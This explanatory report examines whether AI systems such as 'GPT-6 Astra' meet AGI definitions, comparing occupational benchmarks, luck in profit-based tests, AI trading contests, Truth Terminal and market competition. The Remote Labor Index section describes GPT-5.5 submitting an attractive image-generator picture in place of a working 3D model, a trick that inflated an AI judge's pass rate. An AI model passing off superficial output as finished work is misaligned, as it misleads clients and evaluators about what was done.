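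Some researchers also doubt that Astra's test scores show general ability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their warning that the record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation (carefully adjusting the model's instructions). The software around the model also affected its scores. In ARC Prize's own tests, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard software that all models use, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps.

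This objection is weaker than it first appears when the criterion is economic. An employer who wants a spreadsheet finished does not care whether the skill comes from the model or from the software around it. The source would matter if engineers had to adjust the instructions for each new job, because their work would add to the cost and the system would be less autonomous than it looked.

Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but pointed out that OpenAI had to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Investors valued the company at more than $852 billion. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to declare AGI even though its contract with Microsoft no longer did. Jensen Huang's written claim that AGI had arrived with Astra calls for similar caution, because his company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI.

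### Does Astra meet the charter's definition?

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set Brockman's claim beside the charter's definition and described how Astra works in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The model can therefore use ordinary software without engineers building a special connection to each program, which matters for a definition that covers most work.

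Astra is highly autonomous in the sense that it can finish long tasks. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. It is much less clear that Astra can do a whole job without supervision. OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese expected people to delegate more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level", which describes a very capable assistant. Even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly asked for human help in Andon Labs' live test.

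"Most" is the hardest part of the definition for Astra to meet. All the work OpenAI showed at the launch is done on a screen, including designing a circuit board, animating a car's transmission and drafting a tax return. Astra could help a plumber with invoices but could not replace a pipe. If physical work counts and "most" refers to workers, no screen-based system can pass in an economy like the toy economy.

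Astra has a better chance if "most" refers to wages, but the standard is still high. Manual work earns $2.4 million of the $6.4 million in the toy economy, so a system limited to desk work needs to outperform people at more than $3.2 million of work, which is more than 80% of all desk work. A few impressive examples from law, engineering and accounting cannot show that a system has reached that level, because someone would also have to test it on more routine desk jobs, such as handling insurance claims and scheduling deliveries.

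The launch did not show that Astra was AGI under the charter's literal wording. Brockman's claim is most plausible if the definition covers only paid work on a computer, values that work at the wages people earned before AI, and allows people to keep assigning and checking it. Even then, Astra would have to do most of that work better than the people who do it for a living. Fried noted that it was not yet clear how well the model could handle such advanced tasks without making critical errors. A demonstration video shows one contract that went well, but a law firm would also need to know the error rate over many contracts.

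## Occupational tasks: how AI compares with paid professionals

In an occupational-task evaluation, researchers give AI systems many tasks that people do for a living and compare the results with a professional's work or a client's standard. In 2026, the best systems fully completed nearly half the tasks in one test and about one project in six in another.

### The newest results

The higher figure comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks from 55 fields. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the test, runs a leaderboard called *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 56 of 122 tasks completed (45.9%). The Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 53, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 52. The order means little because only four tasks separate first place from fourth.

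The tasks include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register, and finding out why a payment system keeps failing. An agent completes a task only if its output earns full marks. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average rises to 77.4%, so many of its failures were partly right.

The lower figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls interrupted the evaluation when 218 of the 240 projects were complete.

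The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared in October 2025. Some of the increase since then is due to a better set-up. In 2025 the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and agents that worked on a virtual desktop had one hour by default. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. It also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The three new models shared most of this set-up, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably due more to the model than to the tools.

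Even Fable 5's better work often fell short. The Center for AI Safety published three examples that it judged a client would not accept as finished work: an engagement ring, an advertisement for a tree care company, and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the same bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

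Tricks like this are a problem for automatic grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do.

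Newer models do not always do better at professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted an OpenAI benchmark of 44 occupations and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With that gap, Astra would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done too little work on each one.

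### Agents' Last Exam: work with a checkable answer

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) observed that AI had beaten one famous benchmark after another with little visible effect on economic output. They thought this was partly because the benchmarks rarely measured long pieces of valuable work. For their own test, they took the US government's classification of occupations, left out sectors whose main work is not digital, and sorted the rest into 55 fields.

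More than 250 experts helped develop the test, submitting completed projects that had taken days or weeks. Reviewers screened each proposal, engineers turned it into a task that an agent could attempt on a virtual computer, and a committee of experts checked the result. The collection had 1,490 tasks when Sun and colleagues described it, some still awaiting the final check. They published only 150 so that developers could not train models on the rest.

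Software does nearly all the scoring by comparing the agent's output with an expert's. Most tasks have a requirement that the output must meet before it can earn any points for quality. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a cutting machine gets zero if the tool would hit something it should not, however accurate the part would otherwise be.

This method excludes work that has no checkable answer. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" as a task but accept reproducing an existing game, because software can compare the copy with the original. A client who wants a logo to look friendlier has no reference file to compare it with. Sun and colleagues also argue that AI tends to improve faster in a field once the field has a widely used test with verifiable answers. If so, scores on Agents' Last Exam will probably rise faster than AI's ability in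 work that depends on taste.

In the first results, the best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 24.0% of the public tasks, including 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest. Opus 5.5 later scored 38.2% on a very similar set of 147 tasks, according to an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on version 1.1. The change of tasks therefore explains part of the apparent rise from 24.0% to 45.9%, but most of it is real progress.

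Running Opus 5.5 on the 147 tasks cost about $1,340, or $24 for each of the 56 it completed. That is very little for work that took an expert days. However, an employer would not have the hidden answers that the benchmark uses to identify the 56 good results, so someone would have to check all 147, and carefully checking a long piece of work can take hours.

Sun and colleagues also looked at why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three-quarters of failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. It often wrote its own short program instead of using the specialist software a professional would use. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, one of the test's creators regretted its name and said it should have been "Agent's First Exam".

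### SWE-Lancer: software jobs with a price

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, was an early attempt to measure AI ability in money. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million, or about $700 per job. The leading models at the time could not solve most of the jobs.

Price is a natural way to weight a benchmark's tasks. A model that fixes ten $50 bugs but fails to build a $5,000 feature completes ten of the eleven jobs and earns $500 of the $5,500 on offer. The share of money earned is closer to what the clients cared about than the share of jobs completed.

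SWE-Lancer has little in common with Suleyman's test beyond the $1 million figure. The model is given its jobs, invests no capital and has no competitors. It also receives no money, and its "earnings" are the sum that clients once paid people for the same work. SWE-Lancer covers only software engineering, an occupation in which AI is unusually strong.

### GDPval: a blind comparison in 44 occupations

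OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers many more occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. Patwardhan and colleagues scored the models on a smaller set of 220 tasks. The median task took a professional five hours and was worth $175. The researchers calculated this value from the time taken and the median wage for the occupation, not from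 a price anyone had paid.

Other experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. The score is

(wins + ties) / comparisons

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at publication, 47.6%. Its documents and slides looked particularly good, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because an expert might recognise a model's style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so differences of a few points between models are hard to interpret.

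Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what the models could save an employer. A professional would have charged $361 for the average task. Suppose she asks GPT-5 to do it first, spends $86 worth of her time on checking the result, and does the whole task herself if it is not good enough. The expected cost is

model cost + $86 + (1 − w) × $361

where w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 cost less than $1 per task and had a w of 39%, so the total is about $307, a saving of 15%. If she had simply accepted everything GPT-5 produced, the cost would have been 474 times lower than her own.

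Most of the saving disappears because checking takes time and failures still have to be redone. By the same formula, a model must succeed on at least 24% of tasks to be worth trying (86/361 ≈ 0.24). GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5%, would have increased the cost. A model that never failed would cut the cost by about 76%, and nearly all the remaining cost would be for checking. To save more, employers would have to trust the model enough to check less.

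### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index. Scale AI said that freelance projects show clearly what an agent can do alone, because each has a brief, a price and a finished product.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work.

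Trained evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's. They had to decide whether it satisfied the brief as well as the professional's work did, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judged each project, and the majority decided. The main score, the automation rate, is

projects that the AI completed at least as well as the professional / all projects

Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, had the best result at publication, completing 2.5% of the projects. Those projects would have earned it $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

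Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much AI would reduce the cost of the whole collection of projects if clients used it wherever it worked and was cheaper. Suppose a client needs two projects that normally cost $200 and $800, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. The total falls from $1,000 to $805, or by 19.5%. Unlike the automation rate, this figure includes the cost of running the AI.

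That cost can matter on difficult projects. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in 2026, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average human price of $633. The $950 figure is an upper limit because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects would not reach it.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

GDPval suggested in September 2025 that AI was close to matching professionals, but the Remote Labor Index suggested in October that it could do almost none of their work. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

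| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them from their own work | Freelancers sold past projects | Experts submitted past projects |
| Number | 1,320, of which 220 scored | 240 | 1,490, of which about 150 public |
| Time a professional needs | Median of 5 hours | Median of 11.5 hours | Often days or weeks |
| Judge | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators | Mostly software |
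| Success | The expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | The work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's | The output earns full marks |
| Best result at publication | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |

The most important difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index has much more 3D modelling, video, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing, partly because AI could already do many such projects. That made progress easier to detect but lowered AI's first score on the index. GDPval left out work that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication with other people, which probably raised AI's score.

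The two tests also gave different kinds of instructions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, an analysis of both tests, argued that GDPval's detailed descriptions may have suited AI unusually well, while real freelance briefs leave more out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts by more than half, removing hints such as where to find the data or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. Mazeika and colleagues reply in effect that their briefs were complete, because each came from the freelancer who had done the job. But an experienced freelancer can fill gaps in a brief without noticing them.

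GDPval's data suggest that a client's acceptance is a lower standard than an expert's preference, so stricter scoring is probably not another reason for the lower results on tests of acceptance. When GPT-5 lost a comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad its work was. The experts rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" only about 29% of the time, and most often judged it acceptable but worse than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of its work was unfit for use. It would therefore have scored around 80% on GDPval if the test had measured only whether its work was acceptable, twice its actual result.

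The Remote Labor Index was somewhat stricter than GDPval because it required work to be both acceptable and as good as the professional's. However, most of the failures were far from borderline. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, with some deliverables having several of these faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, which would fail under any reasonable scoring rule.

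Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GDPval shows how much AI could help professionals, but not whether it can complete projects without them. GDPval's savings formula is consistent with this conclusion because it assumes that an expert checks everything. The two results are compatible because, in 2025, AI could draft a good report for an accountant to check, but could not replace the architect or animator a client would otherwise have hired.

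### Twenty parts that all have to work

A whole project can also fail when nearly every part of it is good. Suppose an animated advertisement has 20 components, such as the characters, the captions and the timing of the voice, and an AI produces an acceptable version of each one 85% of the time. If the client needs all 20 and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of a successful project is

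0.85^20 ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. A test of single components would report 85%, and a test of whole projects would report 4%, for the same AI.

By the same formula, a moderate improvement on components could produce a sixfold increase in finished projects. An AI that succeeds on 83% of components would complete about 2.5% of the projects, the best result of 2025. To complete 15.8%, the July 2026 figure, it would need to succeed on about 91% of components.

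The components of a real project are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. An AI that cannot operate animation software will fail at almost every component of an animation project, but it may get everything right in a project that only needs code. Suppose the success rate per component is 99% in half the projects and 71% in the other half. The average is still 85%, but the AI now completes about 41% of projects, nearly all from the easier half, instead of 4%.

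Clients don't always need every part to be perfect either. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index allowed the AI the same kind of minor flaws they found in the professional's work. If components fail independently and a client accepts one faulty component out of 20, the chance of success rises from 4% to about 18%. An agent that checks its work can also repair a bad part before delivery, and the critic agent added in 2026 helped with this.

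An AI's project can fail even when each part would pass separately, because some parts must be consistent with each other. For example, a house might look fine in each of four pictures but have a different number of windows in each. Evaluators found inconsistencies of this kind in 14.8% of deliverables.

The evidence on whether AI does worse on longer projects is mixed. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that took a professional less than two hours, and their win rates declined as tasks became longer, as the simple formula predicts if longer tasks have more components. But in the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can write code in minutes that would take a person hours. For freelance work, the kinds of components in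 a project seem to matter more than how many there are.

### From task scores to OpenAI's definition of AGI

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A GDPval score near 50% is weak evidence that an AI meets this standard, because the score is an average over tasks. An AI that won 90% of comparisons in 20 of the 44 occupations and 10% in the other 24 would average 46%, but it would outperform professionals in fewer than half the occupations. An AI that won 55% in 30 occupations and 25% in the other 14 would have a slightly lower average but outperform professionals in most occupations.

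Ties also count in the AI's favour, although a tie does not show that the AI did better than the professional. Agents' Last Exam is more limited in this respect. It compares the AI's output with a professional's finished work and awards nothing above full credit, so even a score of 100% would show only that AI can match the experts.

GDPval covers only 44 of the 831 occupations on its list, and Patwardhan and colleagues call the benchmark a limited first version. It gives each occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it. The public tasks in version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam include 19 from health and medicine but only two from law and two from education and information. None of these tests includes physical work. In the toy economy described earlier, an AI limited to desk work would have to outperform people at more than 80% of that work, and no system has come close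 to that on a broad test of whole projects.

A sample can also become outdated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways. If clients now use AI for simple jobs and hire people for more complicated ones, a high score on projects from a few years ago will overstate how much of today's freelance work AI can do.

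In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expected progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but argued that even high scores would not mean that AI could do digital jobs from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In an office, working out what to do is often a large part of the job. An employee might be told "the Henderson numbers look wrong" and have to find out which numbers, which version of the file, and who changed it.

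Newer benchmarks try to include more of the context in which professionals work. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) found that tasks written by experts state their requirements most precisely, while tasks built from a real workspace, with its many related files, come closest to how managers delegate work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents a series of connected assignments in which they can use what they learned from earlier ones. An accountant usually works faster in her second year with a client than in her first, and a benchmark of separate tasks cannot show whether an AI would improve in the same way.

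In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to deliver its work without discussing it with the client. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues told agents not to ask questions and excluded projects that depend on working with the client or in a team. This makes the test easier because the AI never has to calm an angry client or agree a compromise with a colleague. It also makes the test harder, because a freelancer can usually send a draft and correct it after the client replies. If a client could point out that a video was far too short, the AI might produce a longer one. Scores for first attempts may therefore underestimate what AI could do with a little feedback, although the client would then provide some of the supervision.

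A benchmark may not check even the delivered work in full. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua and Na (2026) analysed cases from GDPval and two other benchmarks and found that all three evaluated less than the work product the task required. For example, a test might confirm that new software gives the right answers without examining the instructions its users would need.

Rare but expensive errors are another weakness. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is a little under 2% of all its deliverables. An employer who used GPT-5 without checking its work would save about $360 per task, but would lose all of that saving if the average catastrophic error cost more than about $20,000, which a wrong diagnosis could easily do.

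Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of savings leaves out the cost of such mistakes and the chance that the human's work is bad. Professionals make disastrous errors too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the people it would replace. A benchmark of 122 tasks is also too small to measure the difference, since a system that made such errors on 2% of tasks would make only two or three. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess agents before companies deploy them, points out that existing tests mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well, and much less whether a company can rely on the agent from day to day.

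Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless had a good reason to test abilities directly. Companies can take years or decades to adopt a new technology, so adoption figures would lag far behind an AI's abilities. Mazeika and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for their test, and warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work it leaves out.

Finally, the AI in these tests never has to find the work. Manus "earned" its $1,720 without writing a proposal or agreeing a price. The freelancers in the study had completed an average of 89 jobs each on Upwork, and had to win clients for them. In the live business tests, agents did worst at finding customers. Leaving out this step matters a great deal for freelancers and shopkeepers, but less for most employees, whose managers give them their work.

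## Market conditions: luck, competition and what a profit proves

Once an agent has to find its own customers, its profit depends partly on market conditions. Luck is the easiest of these to measure, because a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how often an agent with no skill could pass Suleyman's test.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million by luck

Suppose a gambler has $100,000, cannot borrow, and makes only fair bets, which have an average gain of zero. A coin toss is fair if heads wins $1,000 and tails loses $1,000. No bet changes the gambler's wealth on average, whatever its size, so expected wealth (the average over all the ways the bets could turn out) stays at $100,000.

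Let p be the chance that the gambler reaches $1 million, and stops there, before losing everything. In all other cases the gambler ends with nothing, so

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $100,000

and p is 1/10. If the time limit can also stop the gambler with some money left, p is lower, because that money is part of the same $100,000 average. The chance of passing is therefore at most one in ten. Doubling the stake after each loss doesn't help, because a few losses in a row use up all the money. Trading fees make the chance lower still.

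One in ten is a small chance for one entrant but not for a crowd. If 22 entrants each have a 10% chance and bet independently, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. If all 22 run the same model and it makes the same bet every time, they pass or fail together, and the chance stays at 10%. The chance can also be higher than 90%. When ten entrants each back a different horse in a race between ten equal horses, one of them is certain to pass.

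### How much one pass proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the effect of a pass on the odds that an agent is skilled:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a skilled agent passes / chance of passing by luck)

If an unskilled agent passes by luck one time in ten, a skilled agent is at most ten times as likely to pass, so a single pass multiplies the odds that the agent is skilled by at most ten. An initial 1% chance that it is skilled would rise to at most about 9%. Repeated passes are much stronger evidence because the factors multiply.

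| Passes in a row | Largest increase in the odds | Highest chance of skill, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 9% |
| 2 | 100 times | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 91% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Three passes during the same stock market boom would prove much less.

The rules proposed earlier for Suleyman's test require three passes in five registered runs. An unskilled agent with a 10% chance of passing each independent run would manage this less than 1% of the time, so success could multiply the odds that an agent is skilled by more than 100. But if 22 developers entered unskilled agents, the chance that at least one met the standard would still be 17%.

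When only successes are publicized, a single pass is almost no evidence that a model is skilled. Suppose 22 teams run the same model independently, and the public hears only that at least one team succeeded. If an unskilled model had a 10% chance of passing each run by luck, there would still be a 90% chance of at least one success, so the news raises the odds that the model is skilled by at most about 11%.

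Failing a very hard test is weak evidence that an agent lacks skill. If a skilled agent would pass 20% of the time and an unskilled one 10%, a single failure lowers the odds that the agent is skilled by only about 11%.

### Why online retail reduces the role of luck

Suleyman's original test requires the AI to sell goods, and a shop cannot easily get rich from a lucky run of individual customers. An agent selling $25 phone cases needs 40,000 orders to take in $1 million. If customers decide independently, chance typically changes that number by only about 200 in either direction, or half a percent. The agent still has to find a product that people will buy for more than it costs to supply.

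But customers often want the same thing at the same time. An agent could put its whole stake into costumes of a character from an unreleased film. If the film is a hit, the costumes sell out at several times their cost, but if it flops, most of them stay unsold. Even with thousands of separate sales, the agent's result would depend mainly on whether the film succeeded.

Retail bets are not necessarily fair either. If unskilled shops end with g times their starting capital on average, their chance of a tenfold gain is at most g/10. In a boom that increases the average shop's money by half, up to 15% of unskilled shops could pass. In a market where the average shop loses a fifth of its money, at most 8% could. This limit also applies to agents that sell goods, so the retail condition makes a lucky pass less likely but cannot rule it out.

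### Alpha Arena: AI models trade with $10,000 each

Derivatives trading is closer to a series of fair bets, since one trader's gain is another's loss. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the American research lab Nof1, describes the first season of Alpha Arena, in which the lab gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures. These contracts rise or fall in value with the price of a cryptocurrency and have no end date.

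Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It could bet on a price rising or falling, keep its position or close it. It also chose how much to bet and could use leverage to hold a position larger than its own money would buy. Nof1 allowed no human intervention during trading, though it had revised the instructions many times beforehand.

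The season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, published.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
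| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Other accounts differ slightly. ForkLog noted that the contest's own website showed worse figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* put OpenAI's loss at 63%. By Zhang's figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

Qwen's win is very weak evidence of skill. By the same reasoning as before, fair bets can turn $10,000 into $12,231, as Qwen did, up to 82% of the time. Before the competition ended, Nof1 warned that early success might be luck and that its samples were small. It also found that trivial changes to the instructions greatly changed how the models traded.

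A trade that Nof1 published shows how quickly the ranking could change. On the morning of 20 October, Claude had $12,296, slightly more than Qwen's winning balance two weeks later. Its positions were worth about $91,000, more than seven times the money in its account, so a 1% fall in the prices of its three currencies would have cost it more than 7% of its money. If the contest had ended that morning, Claude would have made 23% instead of losing 42%.

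The second contest, called Season 1.5, moved to American shares. It had eight models and ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to a student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. xAI's Grok 4.20 won, but reports of its return vary widely. The news site Aigazine reported 12.11% in one article and a final balance of $14,673, a gain of 47%, in another. The podcast Limitless reported 60%.

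These figures probably differ because each model had several accounts. The contest used $320,000, enough for 32 accounts of $10,000, or four per model. The 12% may be Grok's average, and the higher figures may be the results of its best account. If so, the average is better evidence of skill, because picking the best of 32 accounts favours the luckiest. Even the average is limited evidence, since all of Grok's accounts traded in the same market during the same two weeks.

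According to balances that Aigazine reported shortly after Season 1.5, the first season's two winners, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, had each lost about 40% of their new $10,000. One would expect such losses if their earlier profits were mostly luck, but the losses could also mean that skill at trading cryptocurrencies doesn't carry over to shares. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (late November 2026) still described Alpha Arena as a contest of two seasons.

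Trading on past prices would allow many more attempts, but it can overstate an agent's skill. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports that when Everesteer tested agents that trade futures, they scored much better on randomly chosen days than in private tests in 26 of 28 runs. The gap was smaller when the test days came after the days used to develop the agent. A likely reason is that neighbouring days resemble each other, so developing an agent on Monday's and Wednesday's prices also gives it a good deal of information about Tuesday's. Live trading avoids this problem because tomorrow's prices are not yet available.

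### Truth Terminal: a fortune made of gifts

Luck and people both helped make a millionaire of Truth Terminal, the posting AI that Diamandis presented as proof that an agent could pass Suleyman's test. Lazar (2024) explains in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* that a user of X asked the AI for a crypto wallet address to send it some GOAT, a new meme coin. An unknown person had created the coin, inspired by a joke religion in the AI's posts. When GOAT first peaked at $0.52, the wallet's 1.93 million coins were worth just over $1 million.

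Steve Newman pointed out on his blog, amistrongeryet, that these coins were gifts, not profits from trading the $50,000 in Bitcoin that Andreessen had sent. Truth Terminal therefore did not multiply its capital in the way Suleyman's test requires.

Newman also argued that the market value of a meme coin can be almost fictional. If someone issues a million coins and sells one to a friend for $1, the rest are worth $999,999 on paper, but nobody will pay that for them. This objection is weaker for Truth Terminal's holding, which was less than 0.2% of all GOAT coins. Lazar thought Truth Terminal could probably have sold its coins for a good part of their stated value without moving the price.

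People controlled much of what Truth Terminal did. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among the branches of text the model produced. According to Lazar, Ayrey also removed racist posts and decided which messages the AI would answer, and it could use its money only through him. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, nevertheless call it an autonomous chatbot that generates its posts independently. Ayrey himself held 1.25 million GOAT coins.

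The price of GOAT depended partly on luck. Lazar reports that it fell sharply when someone noticed a spelling mistake and concluded that a human was writing the posts, then recovered to a new peak of $0.85. A coin launched in honour of another AI account, Fi, did not take off. Truth Terminal was good at amusing people, which is useful in advertising, but without a boom in meme coins its jokes would probably have earned it a large following but not a fortune.

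### If everyone has the same agent

Even an agent that owes nothing to luck may stop making money once its competitors can use it too. The argument goes as follows.

1. An unusually high profit comes from an advantage over rivals, such as lower costs or a better product.
2. If every rival can run the same agent, the agent's ability is no longer an advantage over them.
3. Rivals then cut their prices to win customers, until little more than an ordinary return remains.
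4. A capability that everyone has may therefore produce little profit, even if it is very useful.

Two shops with identical agents show the effect. Each starts with $100,000, can supply bicycle lamps for $12 each, including all costs, and reinvests everything over four six-week cycles. The early shop competes only with people, who charge $22 because their costs are higher. Its agent charges $21.50, sells every lamp, and earns a 79% return per cycle. After four cycles the shop has about $1.03 million and passes Suleyman's test.

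The late shop opens a year later, when 50 competitors run the same agent. They have undercut each other until the price is $12.60, so each cycle returns only 5% and the late shop ends with about $122,000. It would fail the test badly, even though its agent decides as well as the first shop's did. Customers now save more than $9 on each lamp.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. The models in Vending-Bench Arena earned less when they competed with each other. AI tools also bring in new rivals. KSL's *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest* reports that registrations for a hedge fund's annual research contest almost doubled in a year, as AI helped more students build trading models. The contest shows how quickly a skill can spread once software supplies much of it, though it does not show that profits in real markets have fallen.

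The argument creates a problem for Suleyman's forecasts. At Davos he expected the necessary abilities to be cheap and widely available by the end of the decade. If he is right, many sellers will use them, and a tenfold return will be harder to make than it was for the first capable agent. Anyone reporting a pass or failure should therefore say how many competitors had access to a similar agent at the time.

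But competition does not always remove the profit. Demand can grow faster than sellers can enter the market. If many more people start cycling at night because lamps are cheap, factories may be unable to keep up, and prices will stay above cost until they can. An early shop may also keep its customers because it has thousands of good reviews, which a newcomer with the same agent cannot copy.

A common skill can still earn a living when the labour to supply it is scarce. Millions of people know how to fit a tap, but plumbers can charge for it because each can visit only a few homes a day. An AI agent can be copied, so its labour is scarce only if the computing that runs it is scarce. In that case, much of the money may go to whoever owns the computers. Much may also go to the owners of other things that agents need but cannot copy, such as a patent, a well-known brand or a shop on a busy street.

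The competition argument is therefore a convincing reason to interpret failures cautiously, but it does not show that advanced AI will never be profitable. A late entrant's low profit is weak evidence about its ability unless researchers also know what its rivals could do.

### What Anthropic's accounts measure

The same problem arises when people judge AI by the profits of the company that develops it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Whether the company made a profit depends on which costs are included.

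| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating income, before share-based pay and charitable contributions | $2.5 billion profit |
| Operating result | $567 million loss |
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss |

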